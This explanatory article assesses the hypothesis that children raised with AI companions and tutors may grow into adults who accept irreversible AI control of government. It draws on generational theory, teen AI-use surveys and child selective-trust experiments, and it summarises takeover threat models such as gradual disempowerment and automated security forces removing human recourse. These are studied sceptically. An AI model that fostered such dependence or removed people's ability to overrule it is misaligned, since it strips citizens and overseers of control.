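# Children raised with AI companions and generational shifts in attitudes toward AI authority

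## What the generational route to AI control is

The generational route to AI control is a hypothesis about how a society could hand its government over to artificial intelligence without anyone winning the argument for it. Children grow up with AI systems as friends and teachers. They get used to believing what these systems say and following their decisions, and the habit lasts into adulthood. The older people who would have objected die without having changed their minds. Eventually most people alive see nothing odd in AI systems running the government, and the few who object are always outvoted.

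AI control here means that AI systems make the decisions that govern a society and people can no longer overrule them. (AI safety researchers also use the phrase for nearly the opposite, methods of keeping AI systems in check.) The two kinds of product that matter most are companion chatbots and AI tutors. A companion chatbot is any chatbot that people use for conversation, friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. An AI tutor explains, sets or marks schoolwork.

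The hypothesis relies on generational replacement, in which a population's average attitude changes because older people die and younger people with different attitudes take their place. The alternative is intracohort change, in which members of a cohort (people born in the same span of years) change their minds. Changing minds usually takes a public argument, which opponents can answer. Replacement needs no argument, so the idea worries people who would otherwise trust open debate to settle how much power AI should have.

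### The chain, and what would break it

The hypothesis needs six things to happen:

1. Children use AI heavily. This fails if use stays occasional, or if parents and laws keep it so.
2. They come to believe it. This fails if familiarity teaches them doubt, and among teenagers it may do so: the World Economic Forum's *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) describes most teens as sceptical of what AI says. Preschoolers accept it more readily, partly because they often can't tell whether they saw a thing, imagined it or heard it from someone. So a lot depends on whether small children simply grow out of their credulity.
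3. They become attached to it. This fails if they go on treating chatbots as tools. The same article has 80% of teens putting real friends ahead of AI companions, and two-thirds finding talk with bots less satisfying than talk with friends. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, introducing After Babel's *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, concede that nobody yet knows how companions will shape emotional development.
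4. They see adult institutions endorse it. This fails if schools teach pupils to check AI systems and overrule them. A blog post from BERA, the British Educational Research Association, warns that children whose surroundings constantly predict and score them may come to feel uncertainty as a flaw, but it also holds that education can still push the other way.
5. They keep these attitudes as adults. This fails if the attitudes belong to childhood, or if some later scandal changes minds at every age.
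6. They replace the people who would have objected. This fails if the objectors pass their objections on to their children. It also fails if older people take to AI themselves, although in that case a society might reach AI control by ordinary persuasion, which is hardly reassuring.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any single link. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, and the links were independent, all six would hold about 12% of the time. They are surely not independent (a child who is fond of a chatbot will probably believe it more), so the true figure could be much higher. The 70% is only an illustration, but it shows why strong evidence of heavy use alone provides little support for the end of the chain.

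### Planck, Mannheim and Ryder on generations

The best-known statement of the mechanism is by the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die", not because it convinces them. Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* prints the German text beside the English. The German says that the rising generation knows the truth *von vornherein*, from the outset. The English version omits that phrase, which is the important part here because the hypothesis about AI is about what people meet first.

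The remark is shaky as history of science. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement* (2014) calls it petulant and points out that the physics establishment soon began to take quantum theory seriously. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones did. But when pre-eminent life scientists died, their collaborators published much less and newcomers moved into the field, roughly as Planck would have predicted. Planck was also talking about a truth with growing evidence behind it, whereas generational replacement can spread a false belief too.

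The sociologist Karl Mannheim set out the theory behind this idea in *The Problem of Generations* (1928). He developed it by imagining a society in which one generation lives forever and no other follows. Such a society would never have what he called fresh contact, in which a new person meets a culture that other people built. Newcomers relate to that culture differently and adopt only part of it. Societies normally forget some things as their members die, so an immortal generation would have to learn to forget.

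Mannheim then argued that the order of experiences matters. Early impressions form a "natural view of the world", and people interpret later experiences through it, even those that contradict it. Someone who spends a lifetime rebelling against a childhood creed is still responding to it. He thought that people absorb most of this first layer without noticing, because adults deliberately teach mainly what has already come into question, and that real questioning begins only at about 17. Each generation also has different opponents, and one that shaped the parents' whole outlook may not exist for their children.

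A generation's habit of treating the conditions it grew up in as normal, and so not noticing earlier losses, is sometimes called a shifted baseline. A woman who remembers arguing with a human official about her pension will see an automated decision as a change, and perhaps as a loss, while her grandson, who has never dealt with such an official, will see it as normal.

But Mannheim's theory is a weak basis for predicting how a generation will view AI. He rejected the assumption that youth is progressive, citing German student associations that were less progressive than the old liberals. His concept of fresh contact doesn't imply that attitudes will shift in any particular direction, so a cohort raised by chatbots might come to despise them. He also held that one generation can split into hostile "units" shaped by the same events, as young Germans after 1800 divided into romantic conservatives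 and rationalist liberals. And he thought that the faster a society changes, the more its old people learn from its young, which would make the succession of generations less distinct than the hypothesis requires. He based these claims on historical cases, not measurements.

The demographer Norman Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, described the same process at the level of populations and called it demographic metabolism. Lutz (2012), in *Demographic Metabolism*, quotes Ryder's definition, a "massive process of personnel replacement", and his remark that a society of immortals would resemble "a stagnant pond". Ryder saw each new cohort as both a possible threat to stability and a chance for transformation, and he added that metabolism does not guarantee change for the better.

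Ryder assumed that people change fairly little over their lives. Lutz instead asks how persistent a given characteristic is. A person's highest level of education barely changes after young adulthood, so the schooling of today's young adults can be used to forecast the whole population's schooling decades ahead. A feeling of European identity changes more easily. Nobody knows yet which of these attitudes to AI resemble. Trust in AI will spread almost automatically as younger generations replace older ones if it is as stable as schooling, but it will change with the news if it is more like an opinion of a product.

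Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, concluded that most, though not all, contemporary cultural change comes through cohort replacement. He used surveys that questioned the same people up to 17 times, and counted a change as real only if someone crossed the midpoint of a scale and did not cross back. He named gay rights as a possible exception, because the prominence of the issue may have changed the minds of people who were already adults. A proposal to let AI systems govern would presumably be prominent too, so adults could well change their minds about it as well.

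### Using AI, believing it and letting it rule

Discussions of children and AI tend to slide between five conditions that can occur separately.

Use is the simplest case. A mother writing in Fortune (2025) recalls that on the drive home from school, her five-year-old asked if they could ask ChatGPT when the dinosaurs went extinct, and ChatGPT gave an answer.

Reliance on AI means no longer being able to manage well without it. A pupil relies on a chatbot if she cannot start an essay until it has produced an outline, even if she considers its outlines mediocre. *How AI is rewiring the human brain* traces this reliance across five generations, from Baby Boomers to Generation Alpha, and describes a widening gap between people who grew up relatively independent of AI and children who depend on it to learn. This claim is about cognition, and even if it is entirely right, it doesn't settle whether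 those children will want AI to govern them.

A person or system has epistemic authority when people treat its word as a reason to believe something. When the same mother asked her six-year-old what ChatGPT does, the girl said, "Mommy, it knows everything." Her answer is a clear example of this attitude, though one child's remark isn't evidence about children in general.

Practical authority is the standing to be obeyed, where people treat its holder's decision as a reason to act. Suppose a boy's study app tells him to skip a party and revise. He thinks the app is wrong about how much revision he needs, but he stays at home because the app decides his timetable. It is just as common for people to believe advice without following it, as many do when their dentist tells them to floss.

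Acceptance of irreversible AI control goes further than any of these. A town might let an AI system assign school places. At first parents can appeal to an official. Later the town closes the appeals office, and then stops keeping the records that a human official would need to do the job. Parents who get a bad place complain but accept it, and it doesn't occur to any of them that the town could decide otherwise. AI control would mean extending this arrangement to taxes, courts and police.

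The last condition differs from practical authority in that people have lost a way out, not in how much they trust AI. A patient can follow a doctor's every instruction and still insist on the right to change doctors. Similarly, a generation could trust AI far more than its grandparents did and be more stubborn about keeping the power to overrule it. Surveys that find high trust among young people therefore don't show that they accept AI control, and surveys that find heavy use show even less.

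### What "Gradual Disempowerment" says, and whether it mentions children

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how people could lose control to AI without a coup. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also depend on human labour and thought, so they would stop working if they ruined the people who supply it. If AI replaces that labour, the second reason disappears, and the first then weakens too. Firms and governments following their ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, even if no AI system sought power.

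The argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas and practices compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to carry them. A practice that badly harmed the people who followed it tended to die out with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. That limit weakens once AI systems can create, select and pass on ideas themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues describe AI companions as one of the pressures towards adopting AI. Most people, they observe, lack easy access to limitless affection and patience from other humans, and AI can supply both. They point to dedicated AI romantic partners and to the growing number of people who describe leading AI models as close friends, and say the same of mentoring, therapy and educational support. Societies have slowly grown wary of spam and social media addiction, but they have had no time to develop similar "cultural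 antibodies" against what the paper calls "genuinely enchanting digital romantic partners". As more of social life runs through AI, people give up more by staying out of it. In the milder version of the outcome, AI companions replace colleagues, advisers, partners and therapists. Kulveit and colleagues consider this "not obviously bad in and of itself", but expect it to leave people much less able to steer their culture.

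The paper mentions children only in a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "Disneyland with no children", his image of a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it. It doesn't discuss children as users of AI, or generational replacement. It does describe how decision-makers who resist the pressure to cut humans out eventually lose their places to those who give in. This competition is among living adults. It could run its course in a few years, and it would affect people who first used a chatbot at fifty just as much as those who grew up with one.

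### Why acceptance could make AI control permanent before anything goes wrong

Societies usually undo bad arrangements because something goes wrong, enough people object, and somebody still has the legal power and practical knowledge to change course. On the generational route to AI control, public objection is the first of these to disappear. Suppose an AI system decides welfare claims and a minister can override it. Overriding it requires staff who understand the cases, and politicians will pay for them as long as many voters want the override. When few voters see the point, a government cuts the funding in a year when the system is working well. People lose control of the system at that point, even though nothing bad has happened yet. If the system starts doing serious harm a decade later, there are no staff left who could take over.

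Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, makes the psychological half of this argument. People notice when they cannot find work, and they notice when their votes stop counting. Culture, though, forms the preferences by which people judge whether they have lost anything, so a cultural shift driven by AI would look to those inside it like a change in what they want. Sahoo names companions, mentors and therapists among the routes, because people work out their values in conversation. He concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations would come too late, and that the rules have to be in place before AI systems reshape the preferences of the people who would write them. The generational version sharpens this into something like a deadline, since the people with a different baseline will not live for ever. (Whether later contentment would amount to consent is a further question.)

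The problem with this reasoning is that if contentment is a symptom of capture, a society that likes its AI systems for good reasons looks exactly like one that those systems have captured. Sahoo proposes measuring participation instead of satisfaction, for example by tracking how much widely consumed culture humans make and how much of people's social interaction is with other people. These measures would detect a shift but would not show that it was bad, and he leaves the thresholds to assemblies of citizens.

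A bigger gap, to my mind's eye of any sceptic, lies in the word "permanent".

Unwillingness to resist does not last by itself, because the contented generation will also die, and its children will have their own fresh contact with AI. AI control can become permanent only if the means of reversing it disappear while the contented are in the majority. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen if security forces are automated, leaving no soldiers to refuse an order, and if states live off AI profits and no longer need their citizens' taxes. Even a furious population might then achieve little, so willingness to resist matters most beforehand, while people can still refuse to build such systems.

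### How much of this is in published work

The parts of this argument have been published separately, but the argument as a whole is mostly inference. Mannheim and Ryder describe the mechanism, generational replacement, without discussing AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human control that involves AI companions, but they don't discuss childhood. Sahoo offers a reason people might not notice the loss.

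Stein (2024) comes closer to describing a childhood route. He proposes adding a "personhood conferral problem" to the standard list of AI risks, which is the question of whether people should grant an autonomous AI moral status and a standing in conversation like a person's. His example is a language model in a lifelike robot body that works as a nanny and comes to be seen as a family member. The example links early attachment to a lasting change in how people see machines, but it doesn't extend to AI control, since a person can think of a robot as family without wanting it to run the country.

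The idea that children who grow up with AI will become voters who accept its rule is therefore an extrapolation. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A child who was six at the time is about ten today and will not vote for years. For now, any evidence on whether such attitudes last has to come from older cohorts and from attitudes to other things.

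## How many children use AI, and for what

Most American teenagers have used an AI chatbot, mainly to look things up, get help with schoolwork and entertain themselves. Fewer treat one as a friend or confidant, though published figures that seem to measure this range from about a tenth to nearly three quarters, depending on who ran the survey and the wording of the question.

Most of the evidence comes from six surveys, three of them run by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) covers teenagers and AI companions. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) covers every kind of AI and children as young as nine. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the main results of a wider census of screen media. Common Sense Media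 is not a neutral pollster. It used its press release for the companion survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), to back a law banning AI companions for minors.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed teenagers and their parents for the Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed pupils at schools in its programmes. Hinduja and Patchin published the sixth survey in the *Journal of Adolescence*, and HealthDay (2026) reported its results.

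| Survey | Sample | Dates | What they asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teens aged 13–17 | April–May 2025 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% ever; 52% at least a few times a month |
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17 | 25 Sept–9 Oct 2025 | Whether they use chatbots, and whether they ever had for each of eight purposes | 64% use them; 54% for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
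| Common Sense Media (AI census) | 1,204 US children aged 9–17 | 18–26 March 2026 | "How often, if ever, do you use or interact with any type of AI?" | 86% ever; 24% daily |
| Youth AI Safety Institute (media census) | 1,211 US children aged 9–17 | Published October 2026 | Whether they had used AI chatbots or companions in their free time | 65% ever; 47% of teens and 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds weekly |
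| The Jed Foundation | About 5,500 US middle and high school students | Oct 2025–April 2026 | Whether they used AI, for what, and in which moods | 4 in 5 used some AI; nearly 3 in 5 when sad, stressed or lonely; over 1 in 10 for companionship |
| Hinduja and Patchin, in HealthDay | Nearly 3,500 US teens aged 13–17 | Published May 2026 | Whether they had used conversational AI, and why | 60% ever; 11% daily or almost daily |

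Pew's survey and the AI census are probably the best guides to the whole country, because their pollsters recruit panel members mostly at random from postal addresses. But the response rate was only 1.2% for Pew and about 4% for the AI census, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. The pollsters weight the answers to match the population, which corrects for differences such as age and region but not for whatever makes a family willing to answer surveys. They also reach children through their parents, and a boy may not report having a chatbot girlfriend on a form sent to his mother's email. The Jed Foundation has the largest sample, but it comes from schools that signed up for a mental health programme, and these may differ from other schools.

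### Why 72% and 12% can both be right

In July 2025, Common Sense Media reported that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. Seven months later, Pew reported that 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The two figures appear to conflict.

A good part of the gap comes from the definition. Robb and Mann described companions as a kind of digital friend or character, available for conversation at any time. They named Character.AI and Replika as examples, and added that ChatGPT or Claude could count if someone used it as a companion. They excluded homework helpers, but their list of companion activities included chatting about anything on your mind, and a teenager who has typed idle questions into ChatGPT could reasonably say yes to that. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports a caution from Jacqueline Nesi, who researches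 teenagers and technology, that the figures may be slightly inflated if respondents counted any chatbot. Some probably did. Companion users should be a subset of chatbot users, yet 72% is more than the 64% Pew found using any kind of chatbot a few months later.

The two figures also count different things. The 72% includes anyone who has tried a companion even once, while Pew's 12% covers a single purpose. When Robb and Mann asked teenagers what they used companions for, 12% chose emotional or mental health support, the same as Pew's figure. A survey by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation also found that 12% of people aged 13 to 24 used generative AI for their mental health.

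Robb and Mann also found that teenagers used companions for practising conversation (18%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) and romance or flirting (8%). Overall, 33% of teenagers chose at least one of these social uses, and 46% regarded companions as a tool or program. If how people use a chatbot determines whether it is a companion, 33% is a better estimate than 72% of the share of teenagers who have had one.

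Other surveys have found higher rates of emotional use. In the AI census, 37% of the children who use AI, or about 32% of all children, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. But more than a third of this group did so less than once a month, and only 13% of users, or 11% of all children, did so every week.

Hinduja and Patchin's numbers are harder to reconcile. Among teenagers who had used chatbots, 60% had sought friendship, 49% emotional or mental health support and 35% romance. Since 60% of the sample were users, that makes roughly 36%, 29% and 21% of all teenagers. The figure for romance is more than double Robb and Mann's, from a sample of the same ages. (News reports often lose the distinction between users and everyone. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* says that 47.1% of the teens surveyed had met at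 least one of the risks in the study, whereas Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, gives the same number as a share of users, which would be about 28% of all teens.)

The Jed Foundation's figure of nearly three in five covers using AI while sad, stressed or lonely, which is broader than seeking comfort. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, said only a very small proportion reported using AI to get help, and she thinks students take "getting help" to mean seeing a professional (Langreo, 2026, *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*). A lot of behaviour falls in between. One 15-year-old said that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would still be fine (Chatterjee, 2026, *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*). He could truthfully say that he used AI when stressed but never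 went to it for help.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) combines use for companionship and use in a bad mood into one figure of nearly two thirds, although The Jed Foundation had put companionship at just over one in ten. It also reports that 90% have used a chatbot, but doesn't explain why this is higher than the foundation's earlier figure of "4 in 5" for any type of AI.

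From these numbers, I estimate that roughly one teenager in ten regularly confides in a chatbot and perhaps a third have tried it.

### What children do with it, and how much

In Pew's survey, the most common uses of chatbots among teenagers were searching for information (57%), schoolwork (54%) and fun (47%). About four in ten had used them to summarise something or to make images or videos, and about one in five had got news from them. Around three in ten used a chatbot every day.

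One teenager in ten does all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 45% do none of it that way. The share who do all or most of it with a chatbot is 20% in households earning under $30,000 a year and 7% in those earning $75,000 or more. Pew also found that 21% of Black teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 8% of White teenagers. If early use does shape later attitudes, it may affect some parts of a generation much more than others.

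Many children use AI before they turn 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. According to the media census, 36% of nine-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, as have 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. The AI census puts use among children aged 9 to 12 at 58%, compared with nearly half in the media census, perhaps because the media census asked only about free time. The AI census figure for all children is 86%, but this counts the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Three quarters of children had come across those summaries, which a child can do without meaning to use AI. The figure for chatbots was 67%.

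AI does not yet take up much of a child's day. On the days they used it, both teens and younger children spent about an hour with it. A typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, and a typical child of 9 to 12 about five. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger ones enjoyed AI "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the census. When researchers asked children to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of the younger group and 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. The Youth AI Safety Institute's two explanations are that children may regard AI as a tool, like a word processor, or may feel uneasy about using it.

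The 80% reported to put real friends first are companion users who spend more time with friends than with companions. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because a teenager could talk to a chatbot for two hours every night and still be counted among them. A third of companion users had at some point taken an important or serious matter to an AI companion instead of a person.

A minority of children would miss AI if it disappeared. In the AI census, 20% of users and 42% of daily users thought a month without it would be hard. Of those who use it for homework, 16% had difficulty starting or finishing the work without it. This is evidence of reliance, but it is self-reported, and most of the children have never had to go a month without AI.

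So the first condition, heavy childhood use, is only partly met. Nearly every American child will soon have used AI, but only about a quarter use it daily, and fewer use it for company. Parents could still limit use, and 58% told Pew they were not OK with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot. But they may not know enough about their children's use to limit it. Only 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

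### How fast use has grown

Pew's surveys show the clearest trend, though the figures are not fully comparable. The share of teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, as K-12 Dive reported. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork* gives the 2024 sample as 1,391 teenagers, recruited through their parents on the same panel that Pew used a year later. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares the 26% with a new figure of 54%. This looks like a second doubling, but the new figure covers chatbots in general, not just ChatGPT.

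But Pew asked about ChatGPT in 2024 and about chatbots in general in 2025, so a pupil who used only Microsoft's Copilot would have counted only in 2025. Use for schoolwork surely grew over that year, but nobody can tell from these two numbers by how much.

Figures on the use of AI for mental health advice have a similar problem. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found that 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous, according to Psychiatric Times' *Quantifying Generative AI Use for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025). A second survey, reported in McBain, Cantor and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), found a rate of 19.2%, according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026). The second survey, which AJMC (2026) dates to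 November 2025, asked 1,009 people about "AI chatbots", listed products such as Snap's My AI, and drew on one survey panel, where the first had drawn on two. Both figures include young adults. In the first survey, young adults were the heaviest users at 22%, so the rate among children was lower than 13%.

Common Sense Media compares figures over a longer period. In 2024, 70% of 13- to 18-year-olds had used a generative AI tool, and in 2026, 86% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used any AI. It warns that the ages and the definitions of use differ. The figures rise in all these series, but none supports a precise growth rate.

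### Whom children believe, and whom they ask first

Robb and Mann asked teenagers how much they trusted information or advice from AI companions. Half answered "not at all" or "a little", 27% "somewhat", and 23% "quite a bit" or "completely". The sample included the 28% who had never used a companion, so some answers were based on reputation rather than experience.

Among teenagers aged 13 and 14, 27% trusted the advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. This could be an age effect, caused by how old people are, in which case the younger group will become warier as it grows up. It could also be a cohort effect, caused by when people were born. In that case, the younger group trusts AI more because it encountered AI earlier in life, and it may continue to do so. A generational shift in attitudes would require a cohort effect, but a single survey can't distinguish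 between the two. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its AI census with new groups of children. Asking the same trust question each time would show whether 16-year-olds in 2028 are as sceptical as 16-year-olds were in 2025.

The AI census took a more practical approach and asked children whom they would go to first, if they had the choice.

| Topic | A trusted adult | An AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
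| Schoolwork | 58% | 23% |
| Health or body | 73% | 12% |
| Decisions about the future | 75% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 5% |

For feelings, another 32% would go to a friend. Among daily users, 27% would take a health question to a chatbot first, although daily use need not be the cause, since children who already trust chatbots have more reason to use them every day. Here the age pattern runs the other way from trust. Only 9% of 9- to 12-year-olds would ask a chatbot first about their health, but 19% of 16- and 17-year-olds would, and for schoolwork the share rises from 14% to 38%. Older teenagers seem to consult AI more while believing companions less, which is a good reason not to infer trust from use. (A 16-year-old may also prefer a chatbot because the question is embarrassing.)

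Many children misjudge what AI can do. Only 35% rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones, while 42% accepted it and 23% didn't know. Among children who claimed to know a lot about AI, only slightly more (37%) rejected it. But the statement is rather crude, because a child might accept it after noticing that chatbots usually get school facts right, and the census doesn't separate that child from one who thinks a chatbot cannot be wrong.

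### What the surveys leave out

All of these surveys are American. Their percentages are a poor guide to Britain, the EU or Asia, because schools, laws and popular products differ there and because generational replacement happens separately in each country.

The six surveys also include no children under nine. The 15-year-old who worried about his chemistry test has a six-year-old brother who already talks to chatbots. Children of that age matter most to the hypothesis because they are meeting AI before they have much else to compare it with.

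The bigger omission is that these surveys measure use well and reliance roughly but don't directly measure authority. The questions about trust and about whom to ask first come close to measuring epistemic authority, the standing to be believed, but practical authority, the standing to be obeyed, hardly appears. Pew came nearest when it asked teenagers whether today's AI would do various jobs better or worse than people. On teaching a skill, 34% expected AI to do better and 26% worse. On deciding whom to hire, which gives the decision-maker power over someone else, 15% expected it to do better and 47% worse.

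Even the hiring question is about AI's competence. A teenager might think AI would choose better employees but still want a person to decide, or think it would choose worse ones but accept it because every employer uses it. To measure willingness to be governed by AI, a pollster would have to ask something like whether a pupil should be able to appeal to a teacher against a mark from an AI system, and whether losing that right would matter.

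## How children decide whether to believe or obey a machine

Surveys record what children say about trust, but a girl who tells a pollster that she trusts a chatbot "somewhat" may in practice believe everything it tells her. For about twenty years, developmental psychologists have tested trust more directly by letting a child hear two sources disagree and seeing which one the child believes. They call this selective trust, and also use the term when a child must decide whether to keep believing a single source that has been wrong before.

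From about the age of four, most children in these experiments favour whichever source has been right before, and it usually makes little difference whether that source is a person or a machine. They are less gullible than the generational hypothesis requires. But a child who judges by track record will also come to believe a machine that is nearly always right, so this caution protects children less as AI systems improve.

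### How a selective-trust experiment works

In one version, by the psychologists Brink and Wellman, both sources are robots. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the procedure. A child watches a video of two robots that differ only in colour, one purple and one orange. A woman asks them to name familiar things, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot gets every name right and the other gets them all wrong. The child then sees a picture of an unfamiliar object, such as a blobby piece of plastic, and a researcher asks which robot the child would go to for the object's name. Finally, one robot calls the object a "gobi", the other calls it a "danu", and the child decides which is right.

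Children aged three to five learned new words from a robot that had been accurate but not from one that had been inaccurate, according to the summary in Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*. The words were invented, so no child could already know them, and the robots' track records were the only useful clue.

The method measures epistemic authority using trivial questions. A four-year-old who picks the wrong name for a plastic object faces no consequences. She might be more careful, or more deferential, if she wanted to know whether a berry was safe to eat.

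*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined the results of 51 studies of children aged three to six, most of them about human sources. Children favoured knowledgeable people and people with positive social traits, and both effects were medium to large. In experiments where children had to choose between, for example, an unpleasant expert and a pleasant person who knew less, three-year-olds showed no reliable preference for the expert, while children aged four to six consistently put knowledge first. The analysis pooled many social traits, so it doesn't show how much familiarity alone matters, which would be useful to know about a chatbot that a child has talked to every day for a year.

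Psychologists disagree about how much reasoning lies behind these choices. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe evidence that children follow simple rules of thumb, such as expecting nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice. But they also describe children as young as three who took a broken toy to someone who had been good at fixing toys rather than someone who had been good at naming them. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a systematic review of 45 articles published between 2008 and 2018, concludes that preschoolers are not naive consumers of information. If children rely more on rules of thumb than on reasoning, however, they could assume that a friendly chatbot is well informed, or that one that answers questions about dinosaurs correctly is kind.

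### Robots against people

*Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises an experiment that gave preschoolers a choice between learning from a competent robot and an incompetent human. Five-year-olds preferred the robot, while three-year-olds had no preference. The results were similar when the robot looked like a truck. Five-year-olds apparently don't need a machine to look human to trust it, so the finding is a little more likely to apply to chatbots too.

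Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a human and a robot naming objects. For some children both were accurate, and for others only the human or only the robot was. Children tended to believe whichever had been accurate, but leaned towards the robot when both had been. This preference is the result that sounds most worrying. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, adds that it was stronger among the younger children, and that older ones moved towards the human.

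This finding is easy to overinterpret because the robot's advantage appeared when children had to choose between two sources they found equally credible. They may have picked the robot because it was more exciting, a novelty effect that Dolan mentions as a limitation.

For *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five in 2017 and 2018. Each child watched only one informant, according to *Do children really have a trust bias?*, an earlier summary of the work. At every age, children believed an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. Older children also treated an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate human alike, but younger children were more willing to keep believing an inaccurate human than an inaccurate robot.

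Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, studied 180 Chinese preschoolers, whose average age was just over four. Each child met a voice assistant, a robot or a human that was either accurate or inaccurate. Children believed the machines that had been right and doubted those that had been wrong, but they generally trusted the humans either way.

These two studies fit poorly with the hypothesis because they suggest that very young children, who should be the most credulous, hold machines to a stricter standard than people. If a father calls a badger a skunk, his child will probably still believe him about the next animal, but may not believe a voice assistant that made the same mistake.

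Children in Stower and colleagues' experiment generally preferred the robot socially, and Dolan reports that they were more likely to choose it as a friend, a teacher or someone to tell a secret to. They tended to think that an inaccurate human, but not an inaccurate robot, had been wrong on purpose. Stower and colleagues conclude that a mistake doesn't necessarily make children less keen to interact with a robot. A child could therefore stop believing a companion chatbot and still want its company.

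### What a mistake costs

Most selective-trust experiments first establish how accurate a source is, then measure children's trust in it. Flanagan and colleagues instead tracked trust as it rose and fell. Over Zoom, 168 children aged four to seven played a guessing game with a partner shown in recorded videos, either a woman or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested a name for a strange object, and the child chose from three names. A bell or buzzer then signalled whether the choice was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

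In the first round, before the children knew anything about their partner, 62% accepted the robot's suggestion and 61% accepted the woman's. Random guessing would have produced 33%. After the partner's first mistake, between 57% and 68% still accepted the next suggestion, depending on the version of the game. After the second mistake, this fell to between 7% and 43%.

Flanagan and colleagues also gave the game to 168 adults, who were more forgiving than the older children. The share of suggestions that players accepted fell between the accurate and inaccurate parts of the game, by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. Four- and five-year-olds did not differ clearly from either group. Some partners said after each error that they had given the wrong answer on purpose. Children lost trust in these partners faster than in those who made honest mistakes,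 but adults did not.

One possible reason, Flanagan and colleagues suggest, is that adults know from experience that few sources are always right or always wrong. Another is that six- and seven-year-olds, who are just starting formal schooling, take a word game more seriously. But the comparison between children and adults is imperfect, because an experimenter guided the children through the game while the adults played alone online. The analysis of how trust changed from round to round was also not the one the researchers had planned.

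When the partner apologised for its mistakes, older children trusted the robot more than they trusted the woman. They may have thought the robot's apology was sincere and the woman's was good manners. Chatbots apologise readily, which could help them keep children's trust, although the effect might wear off. Flanagan and colleagues cite earlier work in which five- and six-year-olds were less forgiving of a person who kept giving the same apology for the same offence.

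The game took about ten minutes, and most of the children came from well-off, highly educated American families. A child who uses a chatbot for a year will see it succeed and fail many times, usually without a buzzer to signal whether it was right.

### From believing to going along

Young children sometimes believe one source but act on what another says. In *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, a zookeeper and a maternal figure each told children about an animal in a crate, and the children decided who was correct. They could then touch the animal, which was really a stuffed toy. Younger children believed the zookeeper, but they touched the animal more readily when the maternal figure had said something positive about it.

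If children respond to machines in the same way, they might believe an AI tutor but follow a companion chatbot. This is speculation, since the experiment involved only people, but it shows why researchers can't use a test about the names of objects to infer whom children will follow.

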